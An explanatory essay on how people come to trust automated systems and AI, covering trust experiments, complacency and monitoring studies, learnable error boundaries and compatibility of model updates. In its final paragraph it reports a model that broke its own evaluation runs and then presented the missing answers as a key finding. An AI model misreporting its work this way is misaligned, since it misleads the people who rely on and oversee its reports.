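Muir and Moray also used a milk plant. Jieun Lee rebuilt it and repeated the experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), a doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba. Operators had to pasteurise as much milk as possible by keeping it between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Cooler milk was recirculated and hotter milk burned. The pump delivered the requested rate exactly, with a constant error or with a variable error. The display of the pump's rate was also either accurate, off by a constant error or off by a variable one. This gave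 nine versions of the plant, and each operator ran every version four times.

In the Tsukuba version, the constant error made the pump deliver 10% more than the operator requested. The variable error was random, and about two-thirds of the time it was no more than 2% of the requested amount, above or below.

In the original experiment, errors in both the pump and the display affected trust. Trust tended to grow with experience when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when the error was variable. According to the abstract, any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

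An operator can work around a constant fault if she knows about it. If a pump always delivers 10% too much and she wants 22 litres a second, she sets it to 20. She can't compensate for a random error in this way, because she doesn't know in advance whether the pump will deliver too much or too little, so she has to watch it and correct it afterwards. Lee and See also cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

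Both kinds of fault involved the same plant, task and operators, but the errors differed in size and in the harm they did. In the Tsukuba experiment, plants with the constant pump error scored 90.8 on average, compared with 95.1 for the variable error. If the original faults were similar, operators lost more trust over the fault that did less damage, which would make predictability a more likely explanation than harm. However, the variable error may also have reduced trust more because it was easier to notice than the constant one.

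The Tsukuba experiment did not reproduce the main result. The type of pump error had no significant effect on overall trust, and average trust was slightly lower with the constant error than with the variable one. The results for display errors were closer to the original pattern. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display, 79 with a constant error and 75 with a variable one, but only the difference between the accurate and variable displays was reported as significant. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 version by Jieun Lee and others as a failed replication.

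This replication is weak evidence against the original because it analysed only nine operators, leaving out three others who had let the plant run dry. Some participants could not identify the errors, and those who noticed them could not tell pump errors from display errors. The pumps also ran at a lower default rate than the one shown in the original plant, which may have made errors harder to see. Operators left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original.

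The second study that Lee and See cite came from research on automation that can take over decisions when time is short. The same three researchers had measured trust in such automation in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999). Moray worked on both studies behind the finding, so they are not fully independent. It is plausible that people can learn to trust automation with a fault they can predict, and some evidence supports this, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

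The finding also doesn't show that uneven reliability is worse than uniform error. A pump that always delivers 10% too much is wrong every time, but predictably. A machine with uniform error is more like the erratic pump, because its user can't predict the errors. A machine with uneven reliability could resemble either pump. Its user can work around the failures, as she would a constant fault, if they occur on tasks she can recognise, but not if they look just like its successes.

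### First impressions and machines nobody watches

Early experience can affect trust for a long time. Lee and See report that when automation was unreliable at first, people trusted and used it less even after it improved. Trust stayed higher when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose.

The updating rule explains this only if a is small. If a is 0.02, about 45% of the effect of initial trust remains after 40 tasks, but if a is 0.2, almost none remains. A fast learner should therefore recover from a bad start, as long as she keeps seeing what the machine does.

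Lee and See describe a loop in which a user who switches a controller off has nothing to observe, so her trust often doesn't recover. Suppose she relies on a machine only while her trust is above 80%, and each failure removes a fifth of her trust (a = 0.2). A single failure then takes her trust below 80%, however many successes came before it, and she switches the machine off for good. If the machine is right 95% of the time, 64% of such users will have abandoned it within 20 tasks, even though all of them would gain by keeping it.

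Distrust can sustain itself, because a user who stops using a machine no longer gets the evidence that could correct her. A user who trusts a bad machine too much keeps using it, so she keeps getting that evidence if she notices the errors. Self-sustaining distrust may help explain another observation in Lee and See's review, that trust seems to drop rapidly once reliability falls below a certain level. Estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and setting.

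Some operators deliberately let a controller run to see how it behaves, accepting worse results for a while. In the last of his four experiments, John Lee found that operators who kept a controller they doubted running also tended to watch it closely. Muir and Moray likewise found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also reject a machine whose record they have seen in full. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants could tie a reward to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites the work as showing that seeing a system's errors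 can reduce later reliance on it.

Losing some trust after seeing errors can be reasonable. Someone who expects a model to be right 95% of the time and finds that it is right only 80% of the time should trust it less. But if the alternative is a human forecaster who is right 70% of the time, they should still choose the model. Learning how accurate each one is would not lead them to pick the human, so algorithm aversion must have another cause, such as judging the same mistake more harshly when a machine makes it.

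One possible reason is that people expect machines to be perfect. Lee and See cite a 2002 study in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it when it proved imperfect. The kind of error may also matter, since a mistake on a task people find easy can make a machine seem less reliable than a mistake on a hard task does.

### How far distrust spreads

After an error, a user may distrust one function, the whole machine, or every machine of the same sort. In the pasteurisation experiments, distrust stayed fairly narrow. Lee and Moray found that it was limited to the faulty controller. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems.

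Keller and Rice got a different result in 2010. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges with automated aids that differed in reliability, and treated a perfectly reliable aid much like an unreliable one, as if both belonged to a single system with one level of trust. The results may differ because the pumps and heater did visibly separate jobs, whereas the aids all did the same kind of job on similar gauges and the participants were also busy flying.

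Distrust may also spread from one AI system to others. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments, each in a different setting, in which an error by one AI system affected people's views of other AI systems. Comparable human errors had less effect on views of other people. The difference seems to arise because people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. If a system's errors come from a fixed way of working, similar systems might well share them. The experiments measured perceptions, so they don't show how many people would stop using the other systems.

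A human's error may have little effect on people's trust in the AI that person works with. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a human expert who had AI support. When the expert failed, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI and in the team did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether trust in the expert fell more than trust in the AI, so the contrast is only suggestive.

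Whether distrust of one system should spread to another depends on what they have in common. A worn valve in one pump is no reason to doubt another pump with its own controller. But two chatbots with different names may run on the same language model, in which case a mistake by one is good evidence about the other. A user who doesn't know what the products share can't tell how far to extend her distrust. She may distrust too many systems and lose the help of ones that work, or distrust too few and meet the same error in another product.

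## Watching for failures when reliability is steady and when it varies

A failure lowers a person's trust in a machine only if the person notices it, and that depends on how often they check. Researchers call it complacency when someone checks an automated system less often than its failures warrant. In the best-known experiment on this, people caught far more failures when the machine's reliability kept changing than when it stayed the same, so uneven reliability may have an advantage.

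### Gauges in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people operated a flight simulation on a computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already reported the main experiment. In that experiment, 24 participants simultaneously kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four engine gauges.

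Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from the middle of its scale. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

For six participants the automation always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%), and for another six it always caught 9 (56.25%). For the other twelve it alternated between these levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

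People using automation whose reliability alternated caught 82% of its failures, while people using automation with steady reliability caught 33%. The difference was significant in every ten-minute block except the first. In the second experiment, where people only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures whether reliability varied or not.

A difference in average reliability can't explain the result. Half of the steady group had the better machine and half had the worse one, so both the steady and the alternating group averaged about 72%. The table shows roughly what the detection rates imply for the 160 faults that occurred while the automation was on, assuming that 33% applies to both steady machines.

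| Automation | Faults it missed | Caught by the person | Caught by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 87.5% | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Steady at 56.25% | 70 | 23 | 47 |
| Alternating | 45 | 37 | 8 |

The alternating machine missed more than twice as many faults as the better steady one, but fewer faults went undetected overall because people watched the alternating machine much more closely.

However, nobody in the experiment used a machine that was steadily 72% reliable, which would have been the direct comparison. The averages match only because the researchers pooled the two steady groups. They found no significant difference between those groups, but with six people in each, they could easily have missed a real one.

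### An early commitment to one view

Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted the result from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. On her account, people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view strengthens each time the device behaves the same way again. Routine, repetition and extremes of workload all encourage this. The researchers therefore expected people using automation of constant reliability to decide early that it needed little watching and to turn their attention to flying, while those using automation of varying reliability would stay more open-minded about it.

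This account fits the timing, since the groups caught similar numbers of faults at first and then diverged. It also fits the results after the automation shut down, when the steady group began to catch more faults but still caught fewer than the alternating group, even though everyone was now doing the same job by hand.

The idea that attention moved to the flying has less support. If it had, we might expect the steady group to have flown better, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in tracking or fuel management. Participants may already have been flying as well as they could, or their attention may have wandered.

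Ordinary learning might also produce the effect. Farrell and Lewandowsky's *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of an operator, built from a network of simple connected units. The model reproduces complacency, the effect of varying reliability, and the effect of occasionally handing a task back to the operator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that such handovers improve monitoring. This suggests that designers can keep people alert without making the machine less reliable.

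### Two replications

In the original display, the gauges sat at the edge of the screen, so people may have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Six people used automation that was steadily 87.5% reliable, and six used automation that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Again, only the steady group monitored poorly. But this time the steady automation was also more reliable on average, so its higher reliability may have contributed to the result.

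Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the original design with 24 people and tracked their eyes. Only the group whose machine was steadily 87.5% reliable did badly at catching failures. People whose machine was steadily 56.25% reliable caught about as many failures as those with alternating reliability, which contradicts the original result. Bagheri and Jamieson suspect that a difference in procedure caused the discrepancy, since they could not obtain every detail of the first experiment.

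They also compared the groups over periods when the machines were equally reliable. When the alternating machines were at 87.5%, their users caught significantly more failures than users of the steady 87.5% machine. At 56.25%, alternation made no significant difference, although the steady group did slightly worse in 11 of the 12 blocks. So the evidence that variation helps is fairly good for a machine that is usually right, but weak for one that is often wrong. A steady 72% machine could fit either case.

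Eye tracking showed that people whose machine had a steady reliability of 87.5% went longer between looks at the gauges than the others did. This difference grew during the first half hour, then shrank. It should have kept growing if they had been growing complacent.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference. Across all participants, those who trusted the automation more tended to look at the gauges less often and catch fewer failures. Trust correlated moderately with the time between looks (0.34) and the share of failures caught (−0.39).

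Failures were more frequent in these experiments than in real equipment, since even the better machine missed one fault in eight. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people could catch a single failure in a half-hour session. Many of those who were also flying missed it, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

### When infrequent checking is sensible

Neville Moray, who had worked on the pasteurisation experiments, objected to calling such people complacent. Someone who divides their attention perfectly between several jobs will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove that they checked too little. Researchers first have to work out how often the person should have checked. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki also thought the word was unfair. Aerossurance's accident investigation article *Complacency* quotes them as writing that to call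 behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

To illustrate the objection, suppose that a person loses 1 point for each look at the gauges, because it takes attention from flying, and 20 points for each missed failure. Each failure is visible for ten seconds, so someone who looks every ten seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes, catches them all, while someone who looks half as often catches half.

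The steady 87.5% machine fails twice in ten minutes, so each of the 60 looks has a 2/60 chance of catching a failure. A look is therefore worth 20 × 2/60, or about 0.67 points, which is less than the points lost by looking. The best policy is never to look, even though this means missing every failure. The alternating machine fails 4.5 times in ten minutes on average, so a look at it is worth 1.5 points. A look at the steady 56.25% machine is worth 2.33 points, so people using either of these two machines should keep looking.

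On these numbers, the replication's results are what we would expect from sensible people, since only users of the steady 87.5% machine watched less. The original results are harder to explain this way, because users of the steady 56.25% machine had the most to gain from watching but did about as badly as users of the steady 87.5% machine.

The instructions may also have contributed. In the original experiment, the researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also to respond to any fault the automation missed. Participants could reasonably have concluded that the gauges mattered less.

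Bagheri and Jamieson took up Moray's challenge in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), which assigns penalties to the way people divided their attention. In their model, the best checking strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. (The calculation above gives a similar result if a missed failure loses more than 30 points, because it is then worth looking at each of the three machines every ten seconds.) By the model's standard, users of the steady 87.5% machine did check inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which again does not fit a slide into complacency.

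The users of the steady, reliable machine probably watched it too little, but they were not necessarily careless. They had few chances to learn how often it failed. Participants in the replication did not find out about failures they missed, so the machine would have seemed more reliable than it was to anyone who seldom checked it.

### When an aid stops helping

The automation in the simulator fixed the faults it found, so even the worse machine saved people work. Many other systems only give advice, and following wrong advice can leave a person worse off than having none. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation, such as warning systems, and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The margin of error was about 14 points, so the threshold could be anywhere from 56% to 84%.

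*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may go on depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when people were doing another task at the same time. They suggest that people depend on a poor aid to save effort for their other work.

A later experiment is broadly consistent with the estimate. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable for a task with two possible answers. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not.

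The threshold does not apply to every machine, though. An aid that is right 60% of the time provides little information on a yes-or-no question, where a coin toss is right half the time, but a great deal when it has to pick the cause of an engine fault from fifty possibilities. The threshold also depends on how well people do unaided and, as the break-even formula shows, on how much harm a wrong answer does.

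### Misses and false alarms

An aid that is 90% reliable may miss problems, raise false alarms, or both, and the two kinds of error affect people differently. In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is holding back when there is no warning. His "reliance" is narrower than Lee and See's, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because they give people reason to doubt the warnings, while misses mainly reduce reliance on silence.

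Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with 68 people who monitored drones using a collision warning aid. People complied more with warnings from an aid prone to misses than from one prone to false alarms, but relied more on the second aid's silence. They trusted the warnings and the silences separately, which is a form of functional specificity. This is also sensible, because if an aid never misses a collision, its silence can be trusted completely even if it often gives false alarms.

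Overall trust fell by a similar amount after false alarms and misses. An earlier thesis, *Type of automation failure* (2004), found that false alarms reduced trust more. The studies may disagree because Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, which leave everything looking normal.

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) asked 96 people to monitor several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and caught fewer failures when they were busier. Unnoticed misses can therefore lead people to trust an aid too much.

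Automation bias is the term researchers use when people let an aid's output replace their own search for information. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. A doctor makes an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it, and an error of commission if, without examining the scan herself, she orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it. Complacency usually refers to poor monitoring, so it overlaps most with errors of omission.

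### From gauges to generated text

Moray's objection is stronger for AI writing, because checking a paragraph usually takes much longer than glancing at a gauge. Suppose that one paragraph in 50 contains a mistake, and that a five-minute check would find it. If a mistake takes an hour to fix, each check saves an average of only 1.2 minutes, so a user who skips it is not complacent. If a mistake takes an eight-hour day to fix, each check saves an average of 9.6 minutes and is worth making.

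Looking at a text may also not be enough to catch a mistake, because a false sentence can look just like a true one, whereas a gauge pointer away from the middle of its scale is visibly wrong. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of someone who accepts a security fix because the AI has been right 99% of the time, and doesn't notice that the fix will slow the program down. This person is paying attention but has left the judgement to the AI. Readers with nothing else to do may therefore still miss mistakes in a text, even though people caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only job.

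It is also uncertain whether uneven reliability would keep readers alert. The simulator's reliability changed every ten minutes, but an AI's can change from one request to the next. Variation can make people watch more closely only if they notice some of the failures. If a user can't see an AI's mistakes, its reliability will seem steady to her even when it varies.

Participants in the simulator also couldn't switch the automation off. Most people who use AI to write can stop using it, and unpredictable faults may make them lose trust in it before they get better at checking it. The experiments measured how well people monitored automation they had to use, so they don't provide evidence about under-reliance.

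Other findings are more likely to apply to generative AI. People who are busy with other work will probably check a usually correct AI too little, as they did with the machine that was consistently 87.5% reliable. They will probably also find omissions harder to catch than additions. A lawyer checking an AI's summary of a contract can catch an invented clause by looking for it in the original, but she may have to reread the whole contract to discover that a clause was left out.

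Tools that help people check can have the same weakness. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) reports an air traffic control simulation with two forms of automation. One highlighted aircraft that might conflict, and a more advanced one did more of the decision-making. People were worse at noticing the advanced automation's failures when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had relied on the highlights to direct their attention. A lawyer who checks a summary only by following its citations could similarly miss a clause the AI left out, because that clause will have no citation.

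## Learning where a system fails

Users who can't check everything a machine produces can still check the parts it is most likely to get wrong, if they know which parts those are. They usually have to learn this from experience, and some patterns of failure are much easier to learn than others.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn where a system fails in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a simulated adviser whose failures they controlled. A system's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong, whereas its decision boundary separates inputs that get different answers. For example, a spam filter's decision boundary lies between the messages it blocks and those it delivers, while its error boundary lies between the messages it correctly blocks or delivers and those it mishandles.

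A user's mental model of the system is her picture of its error boundary. In its simplest form, it is a rule for which inputs to trust the system on. Where the rule differs from the real boundary, she either accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. She can base her rule only on features she knows about, which may not be the ones the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his medication when that isn't in his records, while an AI may have test results that the doctor hasn't seen.

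### What makes a boundary learnable

A boundary is parsimonious if it has a short description. Suppose a hospital's prediction program fails on older patients with high blood pressure. A doctor can remember that as one combination of age and blood pressure. If the program also fails on younger patients with low blood pressure, she has to discover and remember two.

Randomness, which Bansal and colleagues call stochasticity, is how far the errors depart from the description. If the program fails on every older patient with high blood pressure and on nobody else, its errors aren't random, but if it gets 10% of those patients right, they are partly random. Randomness can arise because developers chose a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong, because the outcome is hard to predict, or because the user can't see what distinguishes two cases. The invoice program in the first section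 failed on every file with a hidden formatting quirk and on no others, but its errors looked random to the clerk.

Learning also gets harder as the number of features grows, because any of them might matter. If each feature has two possible values, there are 12 combinations of values for two features when the system has three features, and 180 when it has ten. If the system fails on two of these combinations, the user has up to 66 possible pairs of combinations to consider with three features and up to 16,110 with ten.

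### An adviser on an assembly line

The experiments used a web game called CAJA, in which players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. The player sees some of each object's features, such as colour, shape and size. A simulated AI called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which always finds the right answer. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice loses 16. Computing earns nothing, to represent the time a person would spend doing the job herself.

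The break-even accuracy is therefore 16 / (4 + 16), or 80%, so a player should accept Marvin's advice only on the kinds of object where it is right more often than that. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that players could not become good at spotting defects themselves. Players could learn only when to trust Marvin, based on the money they won or lost after each choice.

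The researchers hired 25 people for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. To exclude people who weren't trying, they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, which left about 19 per condition. Some of the people they dropped may have tried and failed to learn the boundary, so the results could make learning look easier than it is.

On average, players learned as the game went on, narrowing the gap between what they earned and what a player who knew the boundary would have earned. In the paper's example, one player's Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began overriding Marvin on small red circles. She then accepted its advice on small blue circles, lost again, and learned to override those too. She slipped once more on a red one before she apparently realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong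 decisions came before round 45.

Her first rule was too narrow because it covered only some of the objects Marvin got wrong. A rule that distrusted Marvin on all small objects would have been too broad. If there are two sizes, two shapes and two colours, all equally common, a player who knows that Marvin fails on small circles earns an average of 3 cents per object. With the rule "small red circles", she accepts bad advice on one object in eight and averages 1 cent. With the rule "everything small", she gives up good advice on one object in four and averages 2 cents.

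The narrow rule loses her more money in this example, but each loss gives her a reason to revise it. The general rule never loses her money, so to find out that Marvin can handle small squares, she has to compare its advice with the right answer on objects where she has already decided not to trust it. The operator who left a repaired controller switched off had the same problem.

### One exception or two

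Players scored higher when Marvin failed on a single combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

By contrast, adding conditions to a single combination raised players' scores when the number of features was fixed. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors becoming more specific. In the example above, a Marvin that fails on everything small is wrong about half the objects. If it fails only on small circles, it is wrong about a quarter, and if it fails only on small red circles, an eighth. So unless the game compensated by showing those objects more often, the extra conditions also made Marvin more accurate.

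*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same six researchers, states that people found boundaries with fewer conditions easier to learn. Both findings could be true, because a player may take longer to work out a rare failure and still lose less money to it. Simplicity alone is too crude a measure of how good a boundary is, because each extra "and" in the description narrows the failures, while each extra "or" adds a new place to fail and went with lower scores.

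### Errors on both sides of the boundary

To test the effect of randomness, the researchers varied the chance of an error outside and inside the failure region, which is the set of objects that fit the description. In the clean condition, written (0, 1), Marvin never failed outside the region and always failed inside it. In the conditions (0, 0.85) and (0, 0.7), it still never failed outside the region, but its chance of failing inside fell to 85% and 70%. In the last condition, (0.15, 0.85), it had a 15% chance of failing outside the region and an 85% chance inside.

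The table shows the average value of accepting Marvin's advice. The last column is based on the assumption that a fifth of the objects were in the failure region.

| Chance of error (outside, inside) | Accepting outside | Accepting inside | Marvin's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | gains 4 cents | loses 16 cents | 80% |
| (0, 0.85) | gains 4 cents | loses 13 cents | 83% |
| (0, 0.7) | gains 4 cents | loses 10 cents | 86% |
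| (0.15, 0.85) | gains 1 cent | loses 13 cents | 71% |

The best policy is the same in every row, which is to accept outside the region and compute inside it. In the three one-sided conditions, the share of players making the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. In the two-sided condition it stayed close to 50%, with little improvement. (If the researchers judged each choice by whether Marvin turned out to be right on that object, even a player who knew the region could have scored only 85%. That is still far above what players managed.)

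In the one-sided conditions, a player can infer from a single error that the object belongs to the failure region. The player can't infer this in the two-sided condition, because Marvin also makes errors outside the region. If a fifth of the objects are in the region, about 41% of Marvin's errors happen outside it, and a player who looks for what the errors have in common will keep finding counterexamples.

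She also had less reason to try. Accepting advice outside the region gained 4 cents in the other conditions, but here it gained only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent, on average. A player who computed everything herself would have earned only 0.8 cents less per object than under the best policy, compared with 3.2 cents less in the other conditions. Marvin's accuracy outside the region was 85%, barely above break-even, and even a player who knew exactly where the region was would have needed about 200 objects outside it to be reasonably sure that accuracy was above break-even. So distrusting Marvin there was an understandable mistake that cost little. Accepting its advice inside the region cost 13 cents a time, so low stakes can't account for all the wrong choices.

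Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance, but accuracy seems to have differed at least between the randomness conditions. They note that Marvin was right in clearly more rounds in the (0, 0.7) condition, as we would expect if the failure region stayed the same size. For the two-sided Marvin to reach 80% accuracy, only about 7% of the objects could have been in its failure region. The two-sided condition therefore probably had lower accuracy as well as more randomness, and it certainly offered a smaller reward for learning. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three differences.

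The researchers also cite the (0, 0.7) condition as evidence that randomness makes people distrust good advice, because fewer than half the players trusted Marvin even though it was right more often. Some of that distrust may have been correct, since Marvin was right 30% of the time inside the region, and a player who understood the boundary perfectly would have overridden Marvin there too.

### Patterns people miss

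CAJA made learning fairly easy by showing people a handful of features and giving feedback after every choice. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged whether videos showed stalled or flowing blood vessels, with help from one of three AI assistants. One assistant made balanced errors, one mostly missed stalled vessels, and one mostly mistook flowing vessels for stalled ones. Afterwards, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors the assistant made. Whichever assistant they had used, most thought it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel. Of the 33 people who had used one of the two lopsided assistants and answered this question, only 9 correctly identified the kind of vessel on which it made more errors. One condition was enough to describe the pattern, but the pattern was only a tendency, so the result fits the finding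 that randomness hinders learning.

Users can carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next, even when the tasks are clearly different. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. People who finished one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate started the next task expecting 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

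Biswas and colleagues treat the carry-over as irrational, since a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict. A company that builds a good grammar checker may well build a good travel planner, so some carry-over is reasonable when the user knows nothing else. Combined with slow updating, though, carry-over means a user can finish a short task before her trust matches the AI's accuracy on it.

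People can be told where a system fails instead of being left to find out. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), this improved people's predictions of a language model's failures in 10 subjects and worsened them in 4. *Navigating AI Errors*, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in July 2026, notes that little earlier research had directly compared error patterns.

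### When a more accurate version does worse

Even a user who has learned where a system fails may have to learn it again if the developer replaces the system. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

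Suppose she sees 1,000 patients. The old version of the AI makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, whom she assesses correctly herself, so together they make none. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but they are all on elderly patients, and she accepts them. The AI's errors have fallen from 50 to 20, but the team's have risen from none to 20.

The researchers tested this in CAJA by updating Marvin halfway through a game of 150 rounds, which raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For others it was incompatible, because Marvin began failing on objects it used to get right. Compatible updates raised players' scores. Players who got an incompatible update scored lower than players who got no update at all, until they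 had learned the new boundary and their performance settled.

The payoffs help explain this. A player who knows the boundary earns an average of 3.2 cents per object when Marvin is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the more accurate Marvin earns her 15 cents more, which is less than the 16 cents she loses from a single mistaken acceptance. If the update moves all of Marvin's errors to objects where she trusts it and she keeps her old rule, she earns only 0.2 cents per object. With a compatible update, she can keep her old rule and still earn 3.2 cents. An incompatible update might pay off in a longer game if the developer didn't change Marvin again before she recovered her losses.

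Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. They trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, then retrained them on 5,000. The new models were better overall in all six comparisons, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Ordinary training takes no account of the old model, so it does nothing to preserve what users have learned about where the system fails.

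Their remedy is to penalize the new model during training for errors on cases the old model got right. Developers can choose the penalty's weight. At first, increasing it improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point accuracy suffered. If full compatibility would sacrifice too much accuracy, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an article by members of the same team, recommends explaining to users how the model has changed. A more basic difficulty, according to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), is that developers can't calculate the score where nobody knows the right answers.

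Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) extends it to cases that both versions get wrong, because users may have learned to cope with the old version's mistakes and be confused by different ones. On this view, a new model should sometimes repeat an old mistake. Bansal and colleagues had considered training the new model to imitate the old one, but saw copied mistakes as an unfortunate side effect. Which view is right depends on whether the user notices the mistake. A familiar mistake does little harm to someone who always catches it, but someone who has never noticed it would be better off with a model that no longer makes it, or that makes a more obvious one.

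Even small updates to language models can introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompting method, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the older version's correct judgements into errors. Moving back would have lost 21.8% of the newer version's correct judgements, so most users would want the update. But if the new errors were spread evenly, a user who had stopped checking the kinds of document that Llama 3 judged well would now accept about one wrong judgement in 15 on those documents.

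## How the framework applies to generative AI

Lee and See wrote about autopilots, alarms and pump controllers, each of which did one job or a few. A chatbot built on a large language model accepts almost any request a person can put into words, and in late 2026 the quality of its work varies widely.

### How uneven the models are

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model studied the software that runs the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and detect movements of the knob and joystick, and wrote six games on the first try. The research group Epoch AI got less impressive results in November 2026, when it tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good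 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch had run an earlier round in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. Its write-up then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test.

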